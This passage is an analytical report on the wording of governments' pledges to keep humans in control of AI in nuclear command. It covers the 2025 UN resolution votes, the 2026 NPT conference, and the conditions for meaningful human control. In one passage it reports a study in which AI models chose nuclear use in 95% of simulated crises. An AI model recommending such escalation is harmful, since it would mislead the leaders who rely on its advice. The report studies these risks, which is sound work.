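The resolution's second paragraph assumes that some nuclear command systems will use AI and calls for people to stay in charge of them. The resolution does not ask states to keep AI out of these systems. In the preamble, the sponsors expressed concern that AI could shorten the time for a response and distort the information people use to decide, and that malfunctions, intrusions or hallucinations (false outputs that a system presents as fact) could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons.

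The sponsors also built on pledges that governments had already made. They quoted the sentence from Biden and Xi's meeting in Lima and urged "other similar explicit declarations". They placed the Lima sentence in the context of military AI, which only the American readout had mentioned. They also quoted the 2022 promise, but attributed it to France and Britain without the United States. Four of the five powers therefore appeared in the text as examples to follow. Russia, the exception, had opposed the resolution and published its own statement three months after the Assembly adopted it.

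### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Six of the eight opponents have nuclear weapons, and the other two were Argentina and Burundi. Members also voted separately on two paragraphs: the one in the preamble about technical failures of AI, and the operative paragraph that would bring the subject back in 2026. The United Nations record shows how each nuclear-armed state voted:

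| State | AI failures (preamble) | Return to the subject in 2026 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
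| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained |

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) confirm in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

Several press accounts correctly reported that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour of the resolution as a whole, but these states did not all vote the same way. The United States voted against the text, while China, whose pledge the sponsors had quoted, did not. Pakistan voted for the paragraph on AI failures, the only vote that any nuclear-armed state cast in favour of any part of the resolution.

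Among states without nuclear weapons, the vote largely followed military alliances. The 29 NATO members other than the United States, Britain and France all abstained in the committee. So did Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection. South Korea, which had hosted the summit that produced the Seoul clause a year earlier, also voted against the paragraph on AI failures. Australia relies on American nuclear protection too, but voted in favour.

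### Why states that had made the pledge voted against it

France explained the vote on behalf of the three Western powers. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) gives a single reason for opposing the resolution, that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and then repeats the three powers' 2022 promise in full. The Trump administration thus clearly committed itself to the old wording, including "all actions critical to", about six months before it omitted those words from its national report to the NPT conference.

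The complaint about balance has some basis. The sponsors mentioned benefits mainly for verifying disarmament and making it more transparent, and left out uses such as spotting a false alarm. Australia made the same criticism but voted in favour, while Japan cited the need for balance and abstained. The complaint therefore explains why a government might have withheld its support, but not why three governments that already accepted the central demand voted against the text.

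Any of the three governments could have supported that demand without accepting the rest by asking for a separate vote on the first paragraph, as members did for two others, and voting for it. No state asked for one. The three also opposed the paragraph that only put the subject on the next year's agenda. This suggests that they objected partly to the Assembly dealing with nuclear command at all, and that they prefer to promise human control in their own words and interpret the promise themselves. France did not give this as a reason.

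The United States was more open about this objection when it opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. It had voted for an earlier version in 2024. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that in 2025 the US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralised control". Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against the resolution when the Assembly adopted it, according to a United Nations press release. France and Britain neither opposed it nor abstained, so their objection to Mexico's text seems to concern nuclear weapons more than UN discussion of military AI.

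The day before the committee voted, Russia's delegate called the draft premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, and said that any commitment made without agreed terms would be open to many interpretations. He also argued that nuclear-armed states should lead such discussions and should not separate AI from the wider question of strategic stability. Russia's later conduct fits the second argument better than the first. Four months after the vote, it made its own promise without defining either term, and its reported talks on AI and nuclear command before the Shenzhen summit included only China and the United States.

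India's delegate also cited the lack of common understanding, and added that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. China's reasons for abstaining on Mexico's draft, which quoted China's own president, are less clear. In its speech before the vote, which concerned a Japanese disarmament resolution, China rejected attempts to turn nuclear transparency into a uniform standard. It may have abstained over the same concern, since Mexico's draft asked governments to publish doctrine and report on how they apply it.

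Bjertén and Varella, who write for the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will, see "grave danger" in how the nuclear-armed states voted. Four of the nine stated or repeated a promise of human control when explaining their votes, so the votes are weak evidence that any of these governments wants to automate a launch. They suggest more strongly that the governments will not let states without nuclear weapons set the terms of that promise.

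### The sponsors' case

UN rules do not allow sponsors to explain votes on their own proposals, so Mexico made its case when it introduced the draft. Its delegate said that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new body or process, and stressed that its demands applied only until complete disarmament. This last point responded in advance to a concern, shared by many disarmament supporters, that rules for handling nuclear weapons safely make the weapons look acceptable. Mexico also argued that the risk of a catastrophe would grow if the Assembly did not begin to deal with the problem.

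Some supporters thought Mexico had already given up too much in trying to win over the nuclear powers. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the sponsors had dropped "a considerable portion" of their original ambition, only for the nuclear-weapon states "to turn their back". Switzerland praised the sponsors for making the text more balanced, but found it too vague about what human control of nuclear weapons requires and how the follow-up should work. It abstained on the paragraph about AI failures, which in its view confused ordinary computer faults with those specific to AI.

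*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry between states and by the divide between those with and without nuclear weapons. The sponsors had the votes to pass the resolution, but no state that would have to act on it supported it.

### The 2026 NPT conference

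The same divide appeared when the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York on 27 April 2026. Among states without nuclear weapons, the strongest supporters of human control included members of two long-standing groups. According to Mexico, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, had raised concerns about AI in nuclear command during the First Committee's debates. The New Agenda Coalition, which presses the nuclear powers to disarm, consists of Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. All six voted for resolution 80/23, and Brazil, Ireland and Mexico sponsored it.

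These governments treat human control as a temporary safeguard on the way to disarmament, and they have fought to keep that condition in the text. In 2022 the three Western powers presented human control as one of several responsible practices for states that intend to keep nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. Both sides can therefore agree on the wording about control while disagreeing about the text around it.

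AI was a minor subject at the conference. On the first morning, the United States objected to Iran's election as a conference vice-president. The editorial on the opening debate in Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) covers the war in Iran, Ukraine, the growth of nuclear arsenals and nuclear weapons sharing within NATO, but not AI. The draft final document did include AI, in the weakened form that ICAN France noted.

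The conference never adopted the document containing the weakened language. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, took the draft through four versions and then decided not to put it forward for adoption, L'Orient Today (2026) reported. Rauf (2026) notes in *The Bomb Wins Again* that this was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement, after those of 2015 and 2022. On 2 June, Viet told the Arms Control Association's annual meeting that the failure was "not surprising", according to *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026).

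Two review conferences have closed without endorsing the three Western powers' 2022 clause, because a dispute on any subject can block the whole final document. The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so supporters of human control can pass a text there without the nuclear powers' votes. Resolution 80/23 gave them an opportunity to do so again in autumn 2026, but a second majority would not by itself give the nuclear powers a reason to accept wording they had already refused.

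## Which steps from warning to launch do the pledges cover?

Most of the pledges cover only some of the steps from a warning of attack to a launch, and they do not all cover the same ones. The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022 applies mainly to the steps before and after that decision. A government could keep its pledge and still hand much of the work to machines. How much it could hand over depends on the pledge's exact wording.

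### Five wordings

| Text | Undertaking | Role for people | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French working paper, 2022 | "we will maintain" | "human control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "will maintain", "in all cases" | "a human in the loop" | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start and stop nuclear use |
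| Lima, 2024 | "affirmed the need to maintain" ("stressed" in the Chinese readout) | "human control" | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US national report, 2026 | "retain", "in all cases" | "a human in the loop" | "informing and executing the President's decisions to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment" |
| Russian national report, 2026 | "ensures", "on an ongoing basis" | "decisive human involvement and judgment", with "strict control" by the top leadership | "the field of nuclear weapons" |

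The Russian wording comes from the English version that Strategic Simplicity published. The 2026 American wording comes from Daryl Kimball's quotation in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, whose factsheet has the same sentence.

### Step by step

The first six steps below follow the American launch procedure. The seventh, termination, means stopping the use of nuclear weapons once it has begun. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that US doctrine treats termination as part of directing the forces. "If critical" marks a step that a government could plausibly say was not critical, and so leave out.

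| Step | Working paper, 2022 | US review, 2022 | Lima, 2024 | US report, 2026 | Russian report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | If critical | If critical | No | As part of informing | Unclear |
| Assessment | Yes | Yes | No | As part of informing | Unclear |
| Options | Yes | Yes | No | As part of informing | Unclear |
| Decision | Assumed | Assumed to be the president's | Yes | Assumed to be the president's | Yes, by the president |
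| Transmission of the order | Yes | Yes | No | As part of executing | Unclear |
| Launch | Yes | Yes | No | As part of executing | Unclear |
| Termination | Probably | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |

The row for the decision is odd because the three governments' working paper promises human control of actions that inform a decision and actions that carry it out, but not explicitly of the decision itself. The American texts name the president as the person who decides, while the working paper refers only to "sovereign decisions", which identifies the state but not the person. The drafters evidently took a human decision for granted. The wording doesn't mean that France or Britain has left room for a machine to decide, since a government that kept people in control of every step before and after the decision would gain nothing by automating the decision itself. Read literally, though, the working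 paper barely overlaps with the Lima sentence.

Only the two American texts name termination. It matters because a nuclear war could last hours or days, with strikes following a plan until someone stops them. The Lima sentence requires a person to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a machine could still judge whether the strikes had done enough.

Shanahan lists five functions of American nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. Staff do the planning in peacetime, long before any warning, when they choose targets and write the options the president would later see. None of the five texts mentions planning. An official could argue that a war plan informs the decision of a president who opens it years later, but the drafters may not have had anything so remote in mind. Only the Russian phrase "the field of nuclear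 weapons" is wide enough to include planning without such an argument, and for that field Russia promises only that human involvement will be decisive.

### The limiting words

The word "critical" narrows the 2022 texts more than any other, and neither text defines it, so each government can judge for itself which actions are critical. Some of the people who worked on the American policy wanted this flexibility. Chris McGuire, who worked for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and then at the White House, discusses the principle in *Nukes and AI*, an interview on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about technology and China. He recalls that people sometimes restate it as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications), which he calls "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be useful throughout the command system, above all in early warning, and thinks the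 restriction should apply to the decision to use the weapons. Because the pledge covers only "critical" actions, the Pentagon can automate routine work without breaking it.

The 2026 American report drops the words "critical" and "all actions", and the effect of the change is uncertain. The promise could now be wider, because it no longer exempts actions that are not critical. It could also be narrower, because the 2022 review called for a human in the loop for each critical action, while the 2026 sentence calls for one for "informing and executing", which are whole stages of the process. One officer who reviewed a machine's summary before it went to the president might satisfy the part about informing, even if software had done everything before that. The narrower reading fits the grammar better, since "all actions" made the earlier promise apply to every step.

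"In all cases" does not make up for the loss, because it refers to circumstances and not steps. It means the promise holds in a surprise attack, a limited strike or a long war. The 2022 sentence also opened with that phrase, but it applied "all" to steps as well. In the sentence Kimball quotes, the 2026 report applies "all" only to circumstances.

The deletion is only weak evidence of a change in policy. An official shortening the sentence may have thought that nothing had changed, and the administration had stood by the full 2022 wording at the United Nations only months before. McGuire also suggests that the original received little scrutiny. When he proposed a statement on AI and nuclear decisions in 2021, he says, Pentagon officials found the idea strange, and the line "slipped into the review almost because they had bigger fish to fry". His fellow guest Pranay Vaddi, who was the senior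 director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, remembers the line as more deliberate, with the drafters and their superiors wanting some language on AI. Either way, officials did not bargain at length over each term. Other governments would still cite the wording if they accused Washington of breaking its promise.

"Informing" is the broadest word in any of the texts. Taken seriously, it covers everything that shapes what the president knows, which Shanahan shows is a lot. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems. Many other networks and sensors supply them with information or could do so, including intelligence systems and software built for conventional war. Leaders may not know that AI has influenced the information they receive. An analyst might use a chatbot to draft an assessment for an unrelated purpose, and another office might later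 copy a paragraph into a nuclear briefing. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Without disclosure, a government could not tell whether a person had controlled all the actions that informed a decision.

A promise like the Lima sentence can hold even if software assesses the warnings. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov discounted a false alarm that the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* traces to sunlight reflecting off clouds. He was assessing a warning, two steps before the decision to launch. If software in his place had passed the alert upwards as genuine, the Soviet leaders would still have made that decision, and such a promise would have held. They might have doubted the alert themselves, but they would have had less time and no warning from Petrov that it was false.

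The Western and Russian texts both use the word "involvement", but in different ways. The three Western governments promised "control and involvement", so a person who merely took part would not be enough. Promising involvement as well as control also matters, because a government might say that it controls a machine whose rules its engineers wrote, but it would be harder to call that human involvement in what the machine later does. In the Russian text, involvement is the main commitment, and the word "decisive" is needed to rule out a person merely taking part. Russia also promises strict control, but only "at the level of" the highest leaders, which doesn't extend to officers assessing a warning.

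"Maintain" and "retain" commit a government to continuing what it already does. Outsiders do not know how much of the warning and command process the nuclear powers had already automated when they made their promises, so they cannot tell what the promises preserve. The Lima commitment was even weaker, since the presidents only affirmed the need for human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* finds it unclear whether either country has taken steps in line with the Lima sentence. But a government that already leaves the decision to a person can comply by doing nothing, so the lack of visible steps is not a sign of bad faith.

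The Lima commitment covers only the "decision" to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan describes that decision as the end of a long process, which involves many systems and might take minutes or weeks, rather than the single dramatic choice by a head of state that people often picture. There may also be more than one decision. McGuire says a human has to make the first, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and doing so could lead to much else. After that, he expects commanders to delegate and AI to make many decisions, "potentially even including employment decisions". The Lima commitment leaves room for this because it refers to "the decision" in the singular, but the American texts do not, because "in all cases" must include every weapon after the first. McGuire was predicting what would happen in a nuclear war, not setting out policy, but what he predicts would break the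 American promise.

### Machines that inform the decision

All five texts would let an AI sort radar tracks into missiles, aircraft and debris and pass the results to the officers who assess warnings, but they differ in what people have to do. Under the Lima sentence, nobody needs to check the results. The two 2022 texts require a person to control the sorting if it is critical, and a government would struggle to argue that telling a missile from a satellite fragment is not critical. Under the American sentence of 2026, it would probably be enough for an officer to review the AI's conclusions at the end. Russia could say that its leaders' judgment remained decisive whatever the software did.

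The data an AI discards is a harder problem than the data it reports. The AI has to discard most of the thousands of tracks it handles as harmless, and nobody looks at those again. In a false alarm, the discarded data might include evidence that no attack is under way. An officer who saw only the tracks that pointed to an attack would be in the loop, but would find the warning convincing and approve it. To keep the 2022 promise in such a case, the armed forces would need people to control what the AI discards as well as the alert.

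AI could also rank strike options. Vaddi thinks a president could benefit from software that identified targets already destroyed or no longer relevant to the political aim, because people could not keep track of them during a nuclear war. Kimball fears that leaders with little time would receive a menu of algorithm-generated countermoves, and he wants a rule against using AI to select targets, either in the war plan or during a conflict. The Lima sentence allows the menu, since a person still picks from it. The 2022 texts would require human control over how the menu was made, because a president with only minutes to decide will rarely consider options that aren't on it. The 2026 sentence requires a human in the loop for informing the president. That person can't sensibly be the president, so at least one other person would have to approve the menu first.

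In item v of their 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States partly addressed the shortage of time by describing procedures that let leaders deliberate. With enough time, leaders could question a ranking or ask for a different one. But item v does not specify a number of minutes, and no procedure can make a missile take longer to arrive.

### Orders given in advance

The texts differ most on automatic retaliation. A president who fears a surprise attack might order a system to fire at a fixed list of targets if its sensors detect nuclear explosions and it loses contact with the capital. If both happen three hours later, the system fires because of a decision a person made before anyone knew whether an attack would come.

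Whether a human was in the loop depends on the definition. Writing about autonomous systems, the United Nations (2020) considered a human to be in the loop if the system needed human input "at some point during the execution of the task". The president's order meets that test if the task began with the order. The Arms Control Association attributes a stricter definition to the Pentagon, which requires a person to select and authorise specific targets. Even this doesn't clearly exclude the system, because a person did choose the targets. Both definitions concern whether a person gave approval, but the problem in this case is that the approval came too early.

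The 2022 working paper excludes the system most clearly, because detecting the explosions and firing the weapons are both critical to executing the decision, and no person would control or take part in either. The 2022 US review also excludes it, unless the Pentagon adopted the looser United Nations definition. Under the 2026 American sentence, an official could argue that whoever carried out the arming order was the human in the loop for executing the decision. That argument is strained, but including the words "all actions" would have ruled it out. The Lima sentence seems to allow the system, because a human controlled the decision, although the two governments might answer that nobody has decided to use nuclear weapons until they know what has happened. Russia could call the arming order decisive.

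Congress came closer to a prohibition in Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which sets out the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Vaddi reads this as going further than the Nuclear Posture Review, the joint paper or the Lima statement, since it suggests that the commander who carries out an order must act, as well as the president who gives it. He is right about the Lima statement, but the other two texts, both from 2022, already covered execution. Congress added the word "positive", and an officer who watches a system and can stop it, a human on the loop, takes no positive action when the system fires. But the section applies only to AI, and it states what the use of AI "should not compromise", so the Pentagon could still argue that it doesn't cover a system of sensors and simple switches.

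Almost nothing in the pledges forbids pre-delegation, such as a president authorising submarine captains or regional commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with the government. The officers are human, so the Lima sentence and the working paper both permit the arrangement. The American sentences concern "decisions by the President". A captain's launch would not break them, because the captain would either be executing the president's decision to delegate or making a separate decision that the sentences do not cover. In item vi of the 2022 paper, the three governments also promised "persistent positive control" of their weapons. The purpose was to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations, however, and a captain with delegated authority would be acting with authorisation.

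Britain and Russia would have more to explain. Britain committed in June 2022 to human *political* control, but a submarine captain is not a political leader. Russia would have to explain how its Perimeter system fits with the president's decision and the leaders' strict control.

McGuire thinks the United States has little reason to automate its chain of command, because it expects its people to obey a launch order. His reasoning is also relevant to pre-delegation. A government worried that an enemy might kill its leaders can give launch authority in advance to machines or to more people. The pledges make the first option harder to defend in public, but most of them leave the second open.

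### After the launch order

Vaddi describes a case, possibly decades away, in which a president approves one option in a war plan and a group of autonomous weapons already in the region sets out to find its targets. The president gives "overall blanket approval" and does not approve each strike. Vaddi says no American nuclear delivery system works this way now, but he thinks people may come to see benefits in it.

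The important question is who chooses the target, since nuclear missiles already steer themselves. A ballistic missile follows a course that people set before launch, to a target they chose, while a drone that searches a forest for mobile launchers picks its own target. The 2022 texts require a person to take the actions critical to executing the decision, and choosing where a nuclear weapon explodes is surely one of them. Under the American sentence of 2026, the crew that launched the drone might count as the human in the loop for execution, but not under the stricter definition, which requires a person to select the specific target. The Lima sentence permits the drone because it covers only the decision. The Russian text also permits it if Moscow treats the launch order as the decisive human act. This matters for Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is developing. McGuire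 says Washington has long worried about accidents and escalation involving it.

Unlike a missile, a drone can be slow enough to recall, so the American promise about decisions to "terminate" use would have some practical meaning. But a drone that had lost contact, or that an enemy was jamming, could not receive the order and would carry on.

McGuire would be comfortable with a "bright line" against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, though he is less willing to set firm limits on most of the subject. He thinks these weapons would add little to missiles and crewed aircraft, so prohibiting them might be worth more than having them. None of the five governments has explicitly promised to forgo them.

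### Attacks on a rival's command system

All five texts concern a government's use of its own nuclear weapons, so they do not restrict its use of AI in a cyberattack or conventional strike that disables another state's nuclear command. Even the widest reading of "all actions critical to informing and executing" would not cover such an attack, because the attacker would not be using a nuclear weapon.

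Such an attack could still remove human control on the other side. If leaders lose their warning data or their link to the forces, their pledge becomes difficult or impossible to keep. A government that fears this has a reason to delegate authority in advance or automate retaliation, which would weaken its own pledge. An attack might also have this effect by mistake. Kimball points out that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. An adversary that attacked the conventional part of a combined system could seem to be threatening the nuclear arsenal.

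The pledges of human control over nuclear use also don't cover conventional attacks on nuclear weapons or the use of AI to find them. Vaddi suggests that conventional drones waiting near the battlefield could destroy mobile missile launchers, so the United States would need to reserve fewer nuclear weapons for those targets. He sees this as a possible benefit because it might one day allow smaller arsenals. Shanahan and Kimball warn that a state has more reason to fire first if it believes AI can find its launchers and submarines.

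Of the understandings reached so far, only the one Scott Bessent described after the November 2026 Shenzhen meeting would apply to such attacks, because it concerns major military actions with any weapon. The ban on AI-enabled cyberattacks that officials reportedly discussed before that meeting would have covered some of them.

### Would a wider promise have been better?

Kimball calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient". He proposes adding technical barriers, which he calls firebreaks, to stop a command system from acting without human approval. For example, AI used for early warning would have no physical connection to the authority to launch. He also wants governments to report regularly to a group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. These proposals would settle several of the hard cases but would not address pre-delegation. Physical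 separation would rule out the automatic retaliation system, and a ban on AI target selection would rule out both the ranked menu and the searching drone.

Shanahan's criticism is that agreement about automated launch has drawn attention away from the information leaders receive. He considers automated launch the gravest danger, but also a well understood one that governments can prohibit fairly easily. He is less inclined than Kimball to favor prohibitions in advance. He wants armed forces to study how AI affects every system connected to nuclear command, and to add restrictions or prohibitions where the studies justify them. He also accepts that AI could improve early warning.

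McGuire and Vaddi accept that the pledges leave a great deal out, but they doubt that governments could have drawn a useful line anywhere else. McGuire says that he and his colleagues spent considerable time looking for other things that should definitely stay under human control, but found nothing clear because weapons are becoming more automated and the Pentagon is reluctant to restrict itself. Their doubt makes some sense, because a government can say with confidence whether a person or a machine makes the decision to launch, but would find it much harder to say whether people control everything that informs the decision. The Lima sentence covers much less than the 2022 wording, but both sides know what it covers, whereas the 2022 wording refers to critical actions and its drafters have never said which actions those are.

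The critics and the defenders also disagree about how AI would affect the information behind a launch decision. Vaddi expects better data and perhaps more time for the president, so he sees a broad restriction on "informing" as a drawback. Kimball expects false confidence, manipulation and haste, so he thinks a promise that covers only the decision leaves out the part most likely to go wrong. Nobody has evidence of how such systems perform in real crises, which could settle much of this disagreement.

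The other defence is that the narrow text was the one China would accept. Vaddi calls the Lima sentence "much simpler" and "less expansive" than the American one and says he would not call it an agreement. But given the history of US–China arms control, he counts getting the same sentence into two readouts as a win. This defence has some support, since two months earlier China had stayed out of the Seoul text, which used the wider wording. But China may have objected more to the forum than to the words, in which case it might have accepted a wider sentence in a private negotiation. No one has tested this since, and in September 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* still reported no talks on the subject.

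This defence applies only to Lima. The United States wrote the sentence in its 2026 report by itself, so it had no negotiating partner who needed it to drop "all actions critical to".

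## When does a human count as being in control?

Every pledge permits a launch in which software does most of the analysis. Suppose that one program detects missiles in satellite data, a second interprets them as an attack and a third recommends a response. Officers approve each result and pass it up, and a few minutes later the president approves the recommended strike. The Lima sentence requires only the president's decision. Under the wider texts, a government could also cite the officers' approvals. Whether any of these people controlled the outcome depends on what they could have done differently.

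### Five conditions

Most of the proposed tests come from talks that states have held since 2014 on conventional autonomous weapons. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise a list that the UN secretary-general drew from those talks in 2024. A person must have "sufficient information" about the weapon and the situation, and be able to exercise judgement, limit the targets and scale of use, change the mission, and interrupt the system or switch it off. Together with accountability, which several states stress, the list suggests five conditions for the president's approval: time, independent information, understanding of the system, freedom to refuse and accountability.

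A president who has less than ten minutes can understand a recommendation and accept or reject it, but will struggle to find out whether it is based on a mistake. The UN list sets no minimum time. A reasonable minimum would be long enough for the president to question somebody and hear the answer. Experts disagree about whether AI would give leaders more time or less. Either could happen, because a government can give the minutes AI saves to the president or use them to launch sooner.

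Much of the time pressure comes from how a country plans to use its forces. Jiang (2026) reports in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that some Chinese experts see a no-first-use policy as a way to reduce this pressure. The policy does so only if leaders are willing to wait and expect enough of their weapons to survive an attack. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's rocket force, wrote in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed.

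The president's approval most clearly fails the test of independent information. The president believes an attack is under way because the software reported one, and the officers who approved the report may have seen nothing else. The United States tries to avoid this by confirming an attack with several independent sensors. But if one program merges the satellite and radar data, a flaw in the program or an enemy who corrupted its data could make the sensors appear to agree. Jiang recommends parallel systems so that no single failure misleads everyone. At least some of the president's information would have to come from people who had read the sensors without using the program.

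The president also needs to know how far to trust the software. This doesn't require technical training, but AI makes even a general understanding difficult. People often cannot trace how a model reached its conclusion, and models sometimes detect things that are not there, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication.

A president cannot judge whether an alarm is real from the detector's error rate alone. Suppose a detector never misses an attack and gives one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on any day is one in 100,000, then 100,000 days will bring about ten false alarms and one attack, so ten alerts in eleven will be false. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in 100, about 99 alerts in 100 will be real. The president therefore also has to judge the political situation, which the sensors do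 not measure.

Nobody knows these figures with confidence for a real system, because there have been few nuclear crises to learn from. Recommendations are even harder to test than warnings. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate, while people keep the launch decision. Jiang cites a King's College London study in which advanced models tended to choose nuclear use in 95% of simulated crises. That result does not show what a purpose-built military system would recommend, but a president who knew of it might more closely question a recommendation to strike.

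To be in control, a person must be free to refuse in practice as well as in law. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, Petrov's system reported five missiles at its highest level of confidence in 1983, and his instructions were to report the alert immediately. He had to depart from procedure to use his judgement, because an officer who must pass on every high-confidence alert is only relaying it. The president can legally refuse to launch, but may believe that waiting means losing the land-based missiles. The Stanley Center concludes that people also tend to defer to machines, citing the American cruiser Vincennes and the Patriot air-defence system, whose operators relied too heavily on automation.

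A useful test is what happens if the president does nothing. If the system launches anyway, the president is only on the loop. The UN list goes beyond a veto to include the power to change the mission and limit the targets, which a president lacks if they can only accept or reject the software's recommendation.

Accountability is the easiest condition to meet, but it is the weakest evidence of control. A policy brief from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) finds that accountability already gives human control an implicit basis in international law. The ethics committee of the French armed forces ministry has called for "clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution" whatever functions AI performs. In this case the chain is clear because the president gave the order. But the president would be just as responsible after thinking for thirty seconds with no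 other information, and after a nuclear war there might be nobody to hold an inquiry.

Accountability is more useful before nuclear weapons are used, when it covers the officials who test the software and set the alarm threshold. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes decisions in such systems as spread across many places and networked machines, which is a reason to look beyond the person who gives final approval.

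In a reply published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing similarly warns that people nominally in or on the loop often provide only "formal approval or symbolic oversight". He wants governments to be able to demonstrate that their control is real. For nuclear command, he would accept a human either in or on the loop, while the United States has promised a human in the loop.

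### Why states have not agreed on a definition

All these conditions except perhaps accountability are matters of degree, so a definition would have to specify how much of each is enough. States also describe the human role differently. In the talks on autonomous weapons, American officials emphasised that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Britain argued that human involvement would vary with the weapon and the circumstances, and Russia rejected qualifiers such as "meaningful".

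Chinese statements emphasise authority. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that a defence ministry spokesman called in March 2026 for "human primacy" and for control over weapons to prevent a technological runaway. Jiang similarly writes that the Lima principle aims to stop other people or machines from making unauthorised decisions, and so to secure the national leadership's "absolute control". By that standard, the president's approval counts as control because the strike was authorised. A standard based on human judgement would also require that the president had been able to exercise it.

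Other terms have the same problem. According to Su and colleagues, NC3 in China refers mainly to software for command-and-control systems, while the American term covers everything from monitoring to managing the forces. Even experts who had chosen to talk to each other needed parallel American and Chinese lists of terms, so the US team compiled Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

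Governments also have reasons not to define human control precisely. If they defined it for each function, they might have to reveal which functions they have automated. SIPRI (2026), in a backgrounder on China, India and the United States, had to use technical, media and industry reports to work out where people might still be in control, because official policy was unclear. A definition would also limit what armed forces could automate later. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, called replacing a human in the nuclear decision "currently impractical" because the technology had not been fully studied, an objection that could disappear as the technology improves.

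Su and colleagues report that, in closed meetings, officials from some states without nuclear weapons said that focusing on human control might legitimise human decisions to use these weapons. Su and colleagues link such doubts to the removal of the nuclear clause from the 2023 American declaration on military AI. A detailed definition of proper control would make this worry worse.

Other critics think the concept of meaningful human control is itself inadequate. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* accepts that the concept helped to frame the early debate, but argues that it does not capture how people and AI systems influence each other. If software has shaped what the president believes, requiring human approval at the end will not undo its influence.

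Vague wording has the practical advantage that rivals can sign it. Washington and Beijing could agree on a sentence in Lima without settling whether control meant authority or judgement. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute told the South China Morning Post in July 2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic, but that countries broadly agreed on human control over the use of force. In the newspaper's paraphrase, he also counted keeping AI out of nuclear command among the agreed principles. None of the five powers has promised to keep it out, and Sun considers a complete ban unrealistic. Vague wording can therefore lead even a specialist to credit governments with more than they have promised.

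The argument against vague wording is that it lets both sides claim to comply while automating to very different degrees. One government might give its leader an hour to decide and a separate assessment by human analysts, while another gives its leader three minutes and a single recommendation. Both could report that a human was in control, and each might wrongly assume that the other meant the same thing. Su and colleagues quote experts who think that without benchmarks, such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

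The case for vagueness is weaker since Lima, because the two governments have already agreed on a sentence and could discuss what it requires without rewriting it. They might discover that they disagree, but that would be less dangerous in a meeting than in a crisis. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun proposes an approach that doesn't depend on a general definition. It would break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risks at each, and look for red lines that both sides can accept.

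### The proposals of September 2026

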